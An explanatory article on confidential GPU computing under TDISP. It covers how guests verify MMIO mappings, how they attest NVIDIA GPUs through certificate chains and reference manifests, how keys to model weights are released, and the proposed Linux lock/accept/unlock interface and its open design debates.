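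### Why the addresses in the report are not the real ones

The first-page field contains the page's physical address plus a number called the MMIO reporting offset. The TSM includes this offset in its lock request, and the device adds it to every address it reports. This hides the real addresses from the guest, which doesn't need them and could learn from them how the operator has laid out the server.

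The offset is the same for every range, so the distances between pages stay the same. A page listed 40 pages after another in the report is also 40 pages after it in the server's address map. Arto Merilainen, an NVIDIA engineer, calls such addresses "obfuscated (but linear)" in the discussion of an earlier version of the Arm patches, from July 2025 (Kumar K.V, in *coco*).

Because of the offset, the guest also cannot check the host's mappings by itself. It has its own guest addresses and the shifted addresses in the report, but it cannot determine which physical pages the host has mapped them to. The TSM can, so the check requires both the guest and the TSM.

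### How the guest and the TSM check the mappings

On AMD's systems, the guest sends the Secure Processor a request for each range it wants to use. The request contains a range ID, an offset within the range, a starting guest address and a number of pages. The processor's firmware compares the host's mapping with the report and returns a status code. If every page passes, the firmware sets each page's "validated" bit in the table that records page ownership. It also ties the range to the interface so the guest's reads and writes travel on the right encrypted stream.

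The status codes correspond closely to things a hostile host might try:

| What the host does | What the firmware finds | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a page for itself or gives it to another guest | The page is not assigned to this guest | 3 |
| Puts ordinary memory where the guest expects GPU registers | The page is not an I/O page | 4 |
| Substitutes another device's page, swaps two pages or uses one page twice | The page is not the expected MMIO page | 7 |
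| Invents a range that the GPU does not have | The range ID is not in the report | 8 |
| Extends a range past its real end | The pages lie outside the reported range | 9 |

In aliasing, two guest addresses lead to the same device page, so a write to one overwrites what the guest stored at the other. The check catches this because each position in a range has exactly one correct page. The TSM's earlier check of the device's address width guards against aliasing inside the device.

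In Arm's version, the guest gives the Realm Management Monitor, Arm's TSM, the start and end of a guest address range and the shifted device address from the report that should correspond to the start. The monitor may approve only part of the range at a time and return the address where it stopped. The guest's code then advances the start address and the device address by the same amount and calls the monitor again, which keeps the pages in order. The code stops trying if the monitor rejects the request or returns an address outside the range.

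Intel's TSM, by contrast, does not parse the list of ranges, so the guest has to work out which ones are protected and use the TDG.MMIO.ACCEPT call to accept the host's private mappings for them. The TSM enforces the result by sending trusted packets for private addresses and untrusted packets for shared ones. It rejects private mappings for device addresses below 4 GB, so devices for this platform must place protected MMIO behind 64-bit base address registers.

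Guest software must also use the mappings it has checked. Jason Gunthorpe, another participant in the Arm discussion, warns that the host might trick a driver into using an insecure mapping for registers that should be protected. He suggests making Linux's ordinary device-access functions require a secure mapping by default, with a special version for the few places, such as interrupt setup, that can work with either kind.

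### An invented example: a GPU with two swapped pages

This example uses an invented GPU and invented addresses. The GPU has a 16 MiB register range, which is 4,096 pages, and a 64 GiB memory range, which is 16,777,216 pages. Its interrupt table is unlocked and lies behind a separate base address register, so the report omits it. The host has placed the two ranges at 128 GiB and 192 GiB in the server's address map, and the reporting offset is 1 TiB.

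| | Register range | Memory range |
|---|---|---|
| Real first page | 0x2000000 | 0x3000000 |
| First page in the report | 0x12000000 | 0x13000000 |
| Number of pages | 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Range ID | 0 | 2 |
| IS_NON_TEE_MEM | 0 | 0 |
| First page in the guest's address space | 0x8000000 | 0x9000000 |

INTERFACE_INFO is 0x0003, which means the GPU blocks firmware updates while locked and sends its DMA requests without PASIDs. With no vendor-specific information, the report takes 52 bytes: 16 for the header, 32 for the two ranges and 4 for the empty footer's length field.

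Suppose first that the host maps everything correctly. Guest page 0x8000000 maps to device page 0x2000000, the next guest page to the next device page, and so on through all 4,096. The guest requests that the TSM validate 4,096 pages of range 0, starting at offset 0. On an AMD system, the firmware finds the expected page at every position and marks all the pages as validated. The guest repeats the process for the memory range.

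Now suppose that the host swaps two register pages before the guest's request:

```
guest page    expected device page    actual device page
0x8000009     0x2000009               0x2000009
0x800000A     0x200000A               0x200000B    wrong
0x800000B     0x200000B               0x200000A    wrong
0x800000C     0x200000C               0x200000C
```

If nobody noticed, the guest's driver would write a value meant for one register into a different one. Link encryption would not prevent this, because the packet would reach the right GPU on the right stream with the T bit set. The GPU would accept it, since both pages belong to a protected range of a running interface. Depending on the registers, the driver might start a job with the wrong settings or write an address into a register meant for a command.

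A quick comparison would also miss the swap, because the range still starts and ends at the right pages and contains 4,096 pages. Finding it requires checking each page's position. When AMD's firmware reaches guest page 0x800000A, it finds device page 0x200000B and returns code 7. The guest can then refuse the GPU.

The host might instead swap pages in its page tables after validation. AMD's ownership table records the guest address that belongs to each page, and the firmware validates a page only if its entry is marked immutable. The new mapping would therefore not match the ownership table, and the processor would block the access.

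### Where interrupt tables complicate the check

Unlike the device in this example, few real devices have enough base address registers to give the MSI-X table its own, so the table may sit in the middle of a range of ordinary registers. The host usually needs to write to the table, but the registers around it should be private to the guest.

Kumar K.V's first version skipped every range whose base address register also covered the interrupt table. Merilainen objected that this could leave sensitive registers in the same range without protection. He expected a device with an unlocked table to omit the table's pages from the report, which would leave two ranges with the same ID and a gap between them. But Kardashevskiy expected three ranges, with an attribute showing which were unprotected, and would reject any report whose page count differs from the size of the base address register.

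He based this on a rule in the standard that a device must report its ranges in the logical order of its pages, although he admitted that he found the wording hard to parse. If the interrupt table comes first and the report omits it, the first reported page is not the start of the register's range. A guest that treats it as the start will pair every page with the wrong address, and the TSM will reject a good device.

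Merilainen concluded that nobody can interpret the report without knowing the device's register layout, so the driver would have to help. Kumar K.V replied that the guest loads the driver only after accepting the device. Gunthorpe agreed that generic code must be able to do the job and proposed two methods:

- **Align the offset.** If the reporting offset is a multiple of the range's full size, the guest can divide a reported address by that size and use the remainder as the position within the range. In the invented example, the register range starts at a multiple of 16 MiB and so does its reported address, which gives a remainder of 0. A reported address with a remainder of 8 KiB would belong two pages further in.
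- **Let the TSM translate.** The guest gives the TSM a reported address and receives the matching guest address, then confirms that it falls inside the range.

Gunthorpe thought Linux could not use a TSM that can do neither. Williams said that Intel's systems have the same problem. The problem was still open in May 2026, when the discussion in Gunthorpe (2026), in *vfio/pci*, turned to the host. The software that emulates the interrupt table for the guest also splits the range around the table, and the pieces have to match the report. One suggestion was that device makers align their interrupt tables to 4 KiB pages.

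These difficulties are more likely to make a guest refuse a good GPU than accept a bad mapping, as long as the guest treats an unexplained gap as a failure. Skipping the problematic range and continuing, as the early Arm code did, is dangerous.

### What the report leaves out

The report describes configuration and contains no digest of the GPU's firmware, so a GPU running malicious firmware could produce a report in which every field looks right. The firmware could also put false values in the report, because the DSM that writes it is part of the device. The guest has to check the firmware measurements separately before relying on the report.

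The report also doesn't describe what the pages do; that information is in the driver. For example, the report can show that a range has 4,096 protected pages, but not which of them holds the register that starts a computation.

The vendor-specific footer could fill some of these gaps. The standard, as Kardashevskiy quotes it, suggests that an accelerator might use the footer to list its supported algorithms and queue depth, while a storage device might show how its queues map to sections of storage. But the standard leaves the format to the vendor, so the guest can't interpret the footer without the vendor's documentation. Intel's TSM ignores the footer. In February 2026 Williams was still asking how Linux could get vendors to describe similar features in similar ways. A guest can compare an undocumented footer with one from an earlier session, but a difference would not show whether anything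 was wrong.

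## How does the guest check that the GPU is genuine and runs known firmware?

Before relying on the interface report, the guest needs evidence that the claimed manufacturer made the GPU and recognises the firmware running on it. Collecting and checking this evidence is called attestation.

### From a fused key to signed measurements

The evidence begins with a private signing key, which NVIDIA fuses into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, according to its 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The GPU never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. In its guide, Intel similarly asks for a root of trust in every TDISP device, meaning a component that everything else relies on. The root of trust measures the device's firmware, stores the results and reports them, and without it an impostor could claim any identity.

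Gu and colleagues give the most detailed public account of a GPU's evidence, based on tests of NVIDIA's H100 without TDISP. They extracted its certificates and reports by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's driver and attestation tools. The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key rather than with the fused key, called the Device Identity Key. At each boot, it derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. If that firmware changes, so does the attestation key, and the GPU can't keep signing with the old one.

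A chain of five certificates connects the attestation key to NVIDIA. The first contains the public attestation key and is signed with the Device Identity Key. The second identifies the individual GPU and is signed by an NVIDIA provisioning authority. The next three are the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier, the software that evaluates the evidence, gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from NVIDIA's driver. It then replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. After checking the signatures, it checks with NVIDIA's online revocation service (OCSP) whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

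A valid certificate chain shows that NVIDIA made the GPU. The verifier learns about the firmware from the attestation report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The H100's report has 64 measurement records, each with a digest of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and firmware versions.

The GPU refuses to boot firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU's hardware also prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. The measurements are still necessary because they show which release the GPU is running. NVIDIA signs many releases over a GPU's life, and an old one may have a known flaw.

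### Reference values and policy

The verifier needs known digests to compare with the reported ones. NVIDIA publishes these reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). The H100's verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads the matching manifests. It checks their signatures against a separate certificate chain, again using its own copy of the root. It then compares each measurement with the allowed values in the manifests, and a single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

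The verifier downloads manifests based on the GPU's own report, so a GPU with two-year-old firmware can report its version truthfully and match every value in the manifest for that version. A customer who wants recent firmware needs a policy that sets a minimum version. Even then, a match does not prove that the firmware is free of flaws.

Besides checking versions, the policy might require a particular GPU model, or reject an interface whose report shows that the device allows firmware updates while locked.

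Linux developers want to keep such decisions out of the kernel. In a March 2026 discussion of SPDM support, Williams wrote that programs outside the kernel have everything they need to judge a device's evidence. In his design, "authenticated" means only that the evidence is ready to read. Gunthorpe had already asked why the kernel should validate certificate chains when a verifier could do it. Jonathan Cameron, another kernel developer, agreed to leave trust decisions to other software, but he wanted the kernel, when it runs SPDM itself, to check that the device's signature is consistent with the rest of the exchange.

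With TDISP, the TSM runs SPDM instead, so the guest's kernel only receives the resulting evidence.

### How evidence stays trustworthy on its way through the host

The guest can check the rest of the evidence the same way it checks the interface report, by comparing the host's copy with a digest from the TSM. In the proposed Linux patches that Kumar K.V posted for Arm guests in April 2026, the host caches the full evidence, and the Realm Management Monitor, Arm's TSM, gives the guest a digest of each item directly.

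| Item from the host | Contents | Matching digest from the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | The device's certificate chain | `identity_digest` |
| VCA | The SPDM version, capabilities and algorithms that the TSM and the device agreed on | `protocol_data_digest` |
| Measurements | The device's account of its firmware and configuration | `meas_digest` |
| Interface report | The configuration of the locked interface | `report_digest` |

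The check happens while the guest locks the device. Kumar K.V's code carries it out in this order:

1. The guest asks the host to have the interface locked. It then calls the monitor and stores the lock nonce, a value that identifies this particular lock.
2. The guest asks the host to refresh the interface report and the measurements from the device.
3. For each item, the guest asks the host for the size and rejects anything empty or larger than 16 MiB. The host writes the item into shared memory, and the guest copies it into private memory.
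4. The guest calls the monitor again for the four digests and confirms that the lock nonce has not changed.
5. The guest computes its own digest of each private copy, using SHA-256 or SHA-512 as the monitor specifies, and compares it with the monitor's.

If any digest differs, the lock operation fails and the guest unlocks the device. The test code in Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for Arm processors, follows a similar sequence.

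The guest must copy the evidence into private memory, where the host can't change it, before hashing it. If the guest hashed the evidence while it was still in shared memory, the host could replace it after the comparison. The host also can't prepare a different certificate with the same digest, because finding one is infeasible for these hash functions. It can still withhold the evidence, but then the guest refuses the GPU.

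Matching digests show only that the guest has the same evidence as the monitor. A verifier still has to check that the certificates lead to NVIDIA and that the firmware is acceptable before the guest accepts the device.

### How the guest knows the evidence is current

The TSM may have opened the SPDM session long before the guest started, so some of the evidence may be older than the guest. This matters little for certificates, because a GPU's identity does not change and the verifier can check for revocation when it uses them. Measurements are more likely to be out of date, since someone may have updated the firmware after the TSM collected them.

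To detect a replayed reply, the verifier usually chooses a new nonce and sends it to the device, which includes it in its signed reply. A reply recorded earlier would not contain that nonce. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange for NVIDIA's GPUs. Cameron noted in the Linux discussion that a remote verifier can also supply the nonce, which the guest then passes to the device.

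The Arm patches provide a 32-byte nonce field for measurement requests but do not fill it during the lock sequence. According to a comment in Kumar K.V's code, the guest collects evidence at this stage without a nonce. Another function can request measurements with a nonce, but the patch that introduces it marks it as possibly unused. A remote verifier therefore can't tell from the device's signature when the GPU produced the evidence collected during the lock sequence.

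The guest itself has stronger evidence, because it can query the monitor about the current lock. A related patch for the host, also by Kumar K.V, makes the monitor fetch the latest measurements when the guest requests them. The monitor also gives the guest three 64-bit nonces, which identify the current lock, measurements and interface report. These are separate from the 32-byte nonce that a verifier can send to the device. If the lock nonce has changed since step 1, someone has unlocked and relocked the interface, and the guest stops. The guest sends all three nonces back with its requests to validate address ranges, so the monitor can refuse a request based on outdated evidence.

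This procedure may have a gap, because the guest relies on the host to start the refresh and the host could report success without starting it. The guest could detect this by comparing the measurement nonce before and after the refresh, assuming the monitor changes it each time, but the April code compares only the lock nonce. Whether the gap is exploitable depends on how the monitor treats measurements from before the lock.

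Evidence can also become outdated after the check. The NO_FW_UPDATE flag prevents firmware updates while the device is locked, but after a fault the guest has to repeat the check. Williams suggests that Linux could later automate this. The guest would store digests of the evidence it approved, and the kernel would challenge the recovered device with a new nonce and compare the results with the stored digests.

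### What connects the evidence to the guest's interface

Certificates and firmware measurements describe a whole GPU, but a guest may have only one of its virtual functions. Two guests sharing a GPU would see the same certificate chain and largely the same measurements. The guest also needs proof that its own interface belongs to the GPU that the certificates and measurements describe.

Suppose a host has GPU A, which runs good firmware, and GPU B, which runs an old, vulnerable release. The host attaches GPU B to the guest but supplies GPU A's certificates and measurements. All the signatures are valid and every measurement matches a reference value.

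Under TDISP, three links expose the substitution:

- **Certificate to session.** The TSM knows which certificate belongs to the SPDM session, because the device proved that it holds the matching private key when the session opened.
- **Session to interface.** The lock request and the interface report travel in that session, and GPU A can't answer in GPU B's session because it lacks the keys.
- **Interface to guest.** The TSM knows which interface the host assigned to which guest. In the Arm patches, the guest identifies its device to the monitor by a number made from the device's PCI address, and receives the digests for that device.

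The monitor therefore returns the digests of GPU B's evidence, which do not match the GPU A evidence that the host supplied. The guest needs no further proof because it already trusts the monitor to track these links.

A remote verifier has more difficulty because it has no direct connection to the TSM. It receives one set of evidence signed by the processor and another signed by the GPU, and both could be genuine but come from different servers. Gunthorpe said the verifier needs to know that its nonce authenticated a particular SPDM session, that the session belongs to a particular PCI device, and that the device belongs to a particular guest. He presumed that a TSM would provide a Merkle tree signed with the platform's key. A Merkle tree is a structure of digests that lets one signature cover many items. Cameron replied that he would like to know what the various TSMs do, and hoped they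 would not all do something different.

*EAT DA* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, proposes a common evidence format for devices assigned to confidential virtual machines. It focuses on PCI Express devices that support SPDM. Its architecture requires a third-party verifier to authenticate each device before the device enters the trusted computing base.

Without a platform signature over all these links, the verifier has to rely on the software that the guest booted, which the processor's evidence identifies. If that software is known to forward only the evidence of the guest's own GPU, the verifier can treat the processor's evidence and the GPU's evidence as belonging together. Unknown software could forward the evidence of any GPU.

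### Local and remote verification

NVIDIA offers two ways to check a GPU's evidence. With the local verifier, software in the guest collects the evidence and compares it with the reference values. This software still uses NVIDIA's online services for the manifests and revocation checks, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. With the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), local software only collects the evidence and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud, which makes the comparison.

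| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Where the comparison happens | In the guest | In NVIDIA's cloud |
| Online services needed | Manifests and revocation | NRAS, manifests and revocation |
| Result | A verdict inside the guest | A signed token that others can check |
| What the customer must also trust | The verifier software in the guest | The service and the key that signs its tokens |

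With either method, the customer trusts NVIDIA's root certificates, reference values and revocation answers. Using NRAS therefore doesn't require trusting another company, but it does require trusting a running service. An error in that service, or theft of its signing key, could let a bad GPU pass. NVIDIA reduces this risk by running the service in an attested enclave, as NVIDIA's *Introduction* to NRAS explains.

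According to the same page, NVIDIA collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity and certificates, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to operate, secure or debug the service. A customer who does not want to send NVIDIA this information for every check might prefer local verification, although revocation requests also go to NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends the remote option in its title. The advantage is clearest for someone outside the guest, such as a model owner. If the guest only reports that its GPU passed, the model owner has to trust the verifier software in that guest. With a token signed by NRAS, the owner doesn't have to rely on that software for the comparison. A customer who built the guest and verifies its boot measurements already trusts the local verifier as part of that guest, and for them NRAS is one more system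 that could fail.

The host controls the guest's network connection, so it can block any of these services. If the guest treated a missing revocation answer as a pass, the host could hide a revoked certificate. *GPU Evidence Verification*, in NVIDIA's attestation software documentation, shows that programs supply the local verifier with a manifest store and a revocation client. Because the two are separate, a customer could perhaps keep copies of the manifests, but revocation answers have to be recent.

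The processor's evidence also needs a verifier. Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority service describes two independent verifiers, with NRAS checking the GPU. One request can cover up to eight NVIDIA GPUs, and the resulting token gives an overall result and details for each GPU. In NVIDIA's 2026 post, NRAS instead checks the GPU's report together with the processor's measurements. In either arrangement, someone has to specify which guest software is acceptable, and NVIDIA can't know that for every customer's virtual machine.

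### Withholding the key to the model weights

A model owner can make attestation a condition for access to the weights. The owner encrypts the weights before uploading them to the data centre and gives the decryption key to a key broker, a service that releases the key only to a guest that meets the owner's policy. The broker must run somewhere the data centre's operator cannot tamper with it.

With a TDISP GPU, the process could work as follows:

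1. The guest starts and asks for its GPU to be locked. The broker sends it a new nonce.
2. The guest creates a temporary key pair. It obtains a report signed by the processor that covers the nonce and the public key, along with GPU measurements made with the same nonce.
3. The broker checks the processor's signature and compares the guest's boot measurements with those of the software the owner approved.
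4. The broker checks the GPU's certificates, signature, nonce and measurements, either by itself or through NRAS.
5. If both sets of evidence pass, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the guest's public key and sends it. The host carries the message but can't read it.

The broker needs to check both the processor and the GPU. If it checked only the processor, approved guest software might load the weights onto a compromised GPU. If it checked only the GPU, unknown software in the guest could obtain the key and copy the weights elsewhere. The process also depends on the processor's evidence being genuine, since an attacker who could forge it might obtain the key without running a protected guest.

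Existing systems release keys this way for GPUs that use bounce buffers. NVIDIA's software for confidential containers can use Trustee, an open-source verifier and key broker, which has NRAS evaluate the GPU's evidence. According to NVIDIA, encrypted container images and sealed secrets both depend on this step. NVIDIA's 2026 post describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup that does not slow individual inference requests.

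Schambach and colleagues added a third check, on the application itself, because they were concerned about administrators of Kubernetes, the software many data centres use to manage containers. These administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine as its most privileged user, so they could get any key given to the whole machine.

In their system, built with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H200, the owner first attests the key service and gives it a policy. A module in the guest's kernel, which the boot measurements cover, has the GPU driver attest the GPU. The key service checks the evidence from the guest and the GPU, then issues the module a signing key. The module uses this key to sign a digest of the running AI application. The service releases the decryption keys to the application only after checking this digest against the policy. The guest's kernel also disables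 memory dumps, so the administrator can't use one to copy the keys out of the application's memory.

The owner can't take back a key once the guest has it. If the GPU later fails and the host attaches another one, the guest could load the weights onto the replacement without contacting the broker again. So the owner must approve only guest software that either repeats the GPU checks after every new lock, or erases the key when the GPU fails and requests it from the broker again.

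## What happens when the guest accepts the GPU?

After checking the GPU, the guest must tell its kernel and the TSM that the GPU may enter its trusted computing base. Linux developers have proposed a common interface for this on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. In an August 2025 patch, Williams gives each TDISP device three control files, `lock`, `accept` and `unlock`, which programs in the guest use like ordinary files. Developers were still reviewing parts of the design in spring 2026, so details may change.

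### From a detached driver to a running GPU

Kumar K.V tests the Arm version with four commands. Here they are with the check added in its place, and with `$GPU` standing for the device's PCI address:

```
echo $GPU > /sys/bus/pci/devices/$GPU/driver/unbind
echo tsm0 > /sys/bus/pci/devices/$GPU/tsm/lock
      (read the evidence and check it)
echo 1 > /sys/bus/pci/devices/$GPU/tsm/accept
echo $GPU > /sys/bus/pci/drivers_probe
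```

| Step | Guest | Host | TSM | DSM | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detach the driver | Stops the driver, which gives up its DMA buffers and register mappings | No part | No part | No part | CONFIG_UNLOCKED |
| Write to `lock` | Asks for the lock | Passes on the request and asks the TSM to tie the GPU to the guest's private resources | Sends LOCK_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Checks and freezes the configuration | CONFIG_LOCKED |
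| Read the evidence | Checks the certificates, measurements and interface report | Supplies copies | Supplies the means to verify the copies | Watches for changes | CONFIG_LOCKED |
| Write to `accept` | Approves the address ranges and asks for the start | Passes on the request | Opens the IOMMU to the GPU's trusted packets and sends START_INTERFACE_REQUEST | Checks the nonce and starts the interface | RUN |
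| Load the driver | Maps registers and sets up DMA | Should leave the locked settings alone | Enforces the access rules | Accepts the guest's trusted packets | RUN |

The guest writes the TSM's name, here `tsm0`, to the `lock` file. Reading the file returns the name of the TSM that holds the lock, or an empty line if the device is unlocked. A write to any of the three files fails with a "device busy" error while a driver is attached.

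Lock and start requests pass through the host because the SPDM messages to the GPU also pass through it. The guest's request interrupts the virtual machine and reaches the hypervisor, which hands it to the host program that runs that virtual machine. This program calls the host's kernel, which passes the request to the TSM, and the answer returns the same way. Williams treats the host kernel only as a carrier that does not need to understand the contents, but the kernel does sort requests by type. To protect the host from its guests, it allows requests to read TDISP information or change the TDISP state and blocks two debugging types. In May 2026 Williams and Kardashevskiy were still discussing the call that connects the host program to the host kernel.

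When a program writes to `accept`, the guest's kernel first reserves entries for the GPU's private address ranges and then calls the TSM. It marks the GPU as accepted only after the TSM reports success. If the call fails, the kernel discards the entries and continues to treat the GPU as untrusted.

### What changes at acceptance

Until the guest accepts the GPU, the guest's kernel handles DMA for it as for any other untrusted device. When a driver transfers a buffer, the kernel copies the data through SWIOTLB, a pool of shared memory that Linux uses as a bounce buffer. Williams's patch to the Linux kernel's *device core*, the code shared by all device types, adds an "accepted" mark to each device, which other parts of the kernel check. For an accepted GPU, the DMA code skips the pool and gives the GPU the address of the driver's own buffer in private memory.

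In a confidential guest, Linux also tends to convert memory that a driver allocates for DMA into shared memory, since an unaccepted device could not reach it otherwise. For an accepted GPU, this would expose the buffer to the host for no benefit. Kardashevskiy's February 2026 patches for AMD guests switch off this conversion as well as the forced use of SWIOTLB. Kumar K.V's April version for Arm goes further and bars accepted devices from the SWIOTLB pool altogether. A mistake in the kernel's DMA code should then make the transfer fail rather than copy the model weights into memory the host can read.

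Accepting the GPU also changes how drivers access its registers, which they map with a kernel function called `ioremap`. Previously, `ioremap` inferred whether a mapping should be private, and if it couldn't make the mapping private, it silently created an unprotected one. Williams, in *x86/ioremap, resource*, adds an explicit label, "PCI MMIO Encrypted", to the kernel's list of address ranges. If a driver requests a range with this label and the kernel can't map it as private, the request fails. This partly provides the secure default that Gunthorpe wanted for Linux's device-access functions.

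The August 2025 code applied the label to every memory range of the device without using the interface report. That is too broad for a GPU whose interrupt table must stay accessible to the host. Kardashevskiy's later patches use the report to determine which ranges are private.

Williams calls acceptance "a violent operation" because existing MMIO and DMA mappings must be discarded. If a driver stayed attached throughout, its old register mappings would still produce untrusted packets, which the GPU now rejects for protected ranges. Its old DMA mappings would still point into the shared pool, so the driver might keep copying private data there after everyone believed the GPU was protected. Detaching the driver first removes both kinds of mapping. Only the kernel's bus code can change the accepted mark, so a driver can't mark its own device as accepted.

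### Why the driver has to wait

Kumar K.V's commands begin by detaching a driver, so a driver may already have been using the device before the guest checked it. A GPU driver reads sizes, status codes and addresses from the hardware and acts on them, and driver developers have mostly assumed that the hardware can be trusted. A malicious device could return an impossible buffer length and exploit the resulting bug to take over the guest's kernel. Detaching the driver afterwards would not undo the damage, because the compromised kernel would then collect the evidence and report the result.

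The sequence is therefore fine for a test, but a guest in production should keep the driver from attaching at all until the guest has decided to allow it. Gunthorpe made this point in August 2025, according to Williams's reply. Gunthorpe wanted confidential guests to make a policy decision before any driver attaches automatically, and could not find where the code does this. Williams wanted developers to agree on the accepted mark before discussing that policy.

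A driver that attaches between `lock` and `accept` can't use the GPU yet, but it can push the interface into ERROR. Ordinary Linux drivers set two bits in the device's PCI Command register when they load: Bus Master Enable, which allows the device to start DMA, and Memory Space Enable, which makes it respond to MMIO. Both bits are part of the configuration that the lock freezes, so changing either one can trigger the error.

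In 2025, while reviewing an early version of the guest code, Kardashevskiy pointed out that the same danger exists after acceptance. The guest would check and start the GPU, then load a driver that immediately broke the lock. Williams first proposed special setup functions for drivers that account for TDISP, and wrote that supporting other drivers was not a goal.

By August, Williams had changed course and expected most drivers to work without modification. As Gunthorpe suggested, the host now has to set both bits before the lock, and the hypervisor has to intercept and refuse any attempt to clear them while the interface is locked or running. The guest does not trust the host, but the host gains nothing by neglecting this duty. The GPU goes into ERROR, and the guest must lock and accept it again. One of Kardashevskiy's 2026 patches also stops Linux from touching the Command register unnecessarily.

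Some devices need their driver to configure them before they are ready to be locked. For these, Williams allows a longer sequence:

1. The driver attaches, configures the device and leaves again, asking the kernel to try it later.
2. The guest locks the device and checks the evidence.
3. The guest accepts the device.
4. The driver attaches a second time and starts normal work.

Gunthorpe worried that the kernel would retry the driver endlessly during boot. Williams answered that the kernel retries only after certain events, such as another driver finishing its setup, and then waits for a program to explicitly attach the driver. The first time the driver runs, it is still exposed to an unchecked device, so it should handle no secrets and trust as little as possible of what it reads from the device. Williams would prefer that vendors design hardware that is ready to lock from the start. Vendors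 that don't would have to explain the extra step to their customers.

### If DMA starts before the check

If the guest opened its private memory to the GPU and checked the evidence a second later, an impostor could copy encryption keys out of memory during that second. The guest would then find the bad certificate and reject the device, but the impostor would already have the keys.

An impostor device can ignore the rule against DMA in CONFIG_LOCKED, so the guest depends on the TSM to keep the device out of private memory until the guest accepts it. For the same reason, the Arm patches enable DMA in a separate last step, after attestation succeeds.

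The early code could lock and accept a device but not check it. The first version of the guest patches, from May 2025, had no way to retrieve evidence and treated it as valid. Kardashevskiy's 2026 series puts attestation of certificates and measurements in a later phase than locking and accepting. A guest running such a kernel can go through every TDISP state without anyone checking the GPU's certificates or measurements.

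### If the GPU resets between check and use

The host can reset or stop the GPU at any point, including between a successful check and the write to `accept`. If it does so then, the start request fails, and the lock nonce prevents the guest's approval from applying to a new lock.

A reset after acceptance but before the driver loads is more awkward, because the guest's kernel may not detect it. The accepted mark is a bit in the guest's memory, and Williams's August code doesn't clear it when the GPU enters ERROR. The driver would then load as usual, map the registers as private, prepare buffers for direct DMA, and fail soon afterwards. This would waste time but wouldn't leak data, because the processor and the GPU enforce the protection and the mark only controls how Linux behaves.

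When the guest unlocks the GPU, Linux has to stop treating it as trusted. Williams's code removes the private address ranges and clears the accepted mark before it requests the unlock from the TSM. The guest must detach the driver first, because otherwise a driver that had been working with private mappings would be operating an unprotected device.

### Should the driver or a program start the GPU?

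Williams and Kardashevskiy disagreed in mid-2025 about what should trigger the move to RUN. Williams wanted a program in the guest to mark the GPU as acceptable and the driver to start it. If the program started the GPU directly, the GPU would be live for an indefinite time with no driver to manage it. It might, for example, send interrupts that only its driver can silence. A general-purpose program also can't check a device's condition beyond what the interface report contains.

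Kardashevskiy saw less of a problem because the operating system could ignore stray interrupts, the guest had no reason to touch the registers early, and AMD's processors can block DMA until the guest is ready. Kardashevskiy preferred to finish attestation and acceptance before loading the driver.

The August patch follows the second order, although Williams had argued for the first in June. Writing to `accept` starts the GPU while no driver is attached. Ordinary drivers therefore need no TDISP code, which matters for customers who want to use the same GPU driver inside and outside a confidential guest. The interval that worried Williams still exists, but a script can keep it short by loading the driver right after acceptance.

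### Who decides whether the GPU is good enough?

Linux has traditionally trusted whatever hardware it finds. Attempts to change this for confidential guests go back at least to 2021, when Intel developers proposed a kernel filter to limit which drivers could attach to devices. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's driver core, objected that programs outside the kernel should make such decisions, as usbguard had done for USB devices for a decade. Andi Kleen of Intel asked whether drivers built into the kernel would then have to wait for usbguard to start. Kroah-Hartman said yes, and Kleen replied that this would not work for confidential guests.

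The filter was never merged into the kernel. Waiting is hard with a device such as the guest's disk, which the guest may need before it can run any program. It is easier with a GPU because a guest can usually finish booting without one.

The TDISP patches have followed Kroah-Hartman's principle from the start, with the kernel supplying evidence and a program in the guest judging it. Lukas Wunner, a Linux developer working on device authentication, made the main argument for a larger kernel role. Wunner wanted a machine that wakes from sleep to authenticate its devices again before any program is running. Williams considered this a separate problem that could wait, because early TDISP systems are in data centres. Gunthorpe did not object to an optional built-in policy but asked for a solid reason to have one. Gunthorpe was not persuaded by the claim that small devices lack the storage for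 a checking program, since such a program would only check a few certificates with an already installed library.

Leaving the decision to a program seems right, because policies differ and change more often than kernels do. But any program with permission to write to the `accept` file can write a 1 to it, and the common kernel code doesn't check whether anyone has read the evidence. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the program that writes the 1 and on how well the guest controls which other programs can. In the 2025 exchange, Williams was not worried about a related loophole, in which the guest's owner loads a driver that disregards acceptance, because Williams considered that the owner's decision.

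A model owner who does not run the guest has less control over whether it accepts the GPU. As a remote verifier, the owner can't write to the guest's files and can only withhold the key to the weights. The owner checks the guest's boot measurements before releasing the key. Those measurements should cover the program that accepts the GPU, because a different program might accept a bad GPU after the key has arrived.

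### Rejecting a GPU

To reject a locked GPU, the program writes the TSM's name to `unlock` instead of writing 1 to `accept`. The interface goes back to CONFIG_UNLOCKED without having had access to private memory.

After a rejection, the GPU is still attached to the guest, and Linux may load a driver for it as an ordinary untrusted device. SWIOTLB would then copy the driver's data into shared memory without encrypting it. Unless the driver encrypts the data itself, as NVIDIA's does for Hopper GPUs, the host could read every prompt sent to the GPU. Software that checks only for a working GPU might not detect that the GPU was rejected. A guest that needs a confidential GPU therefore has to block the driver after a rejection, or at least make its application check the contents of `accept` before sending any data.

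### Recovering from an error during a job

A link fault can put a GPU's interface into ERROR halfway through a long computation, and the interface can't return directly from ERROR to RUN.

By default, as Williams explained in March 2026, a TDISP device drops out of the trusted computing base after such an event, and a program in the guest has to lock and accept it again. In practice the recovery would run as follows:

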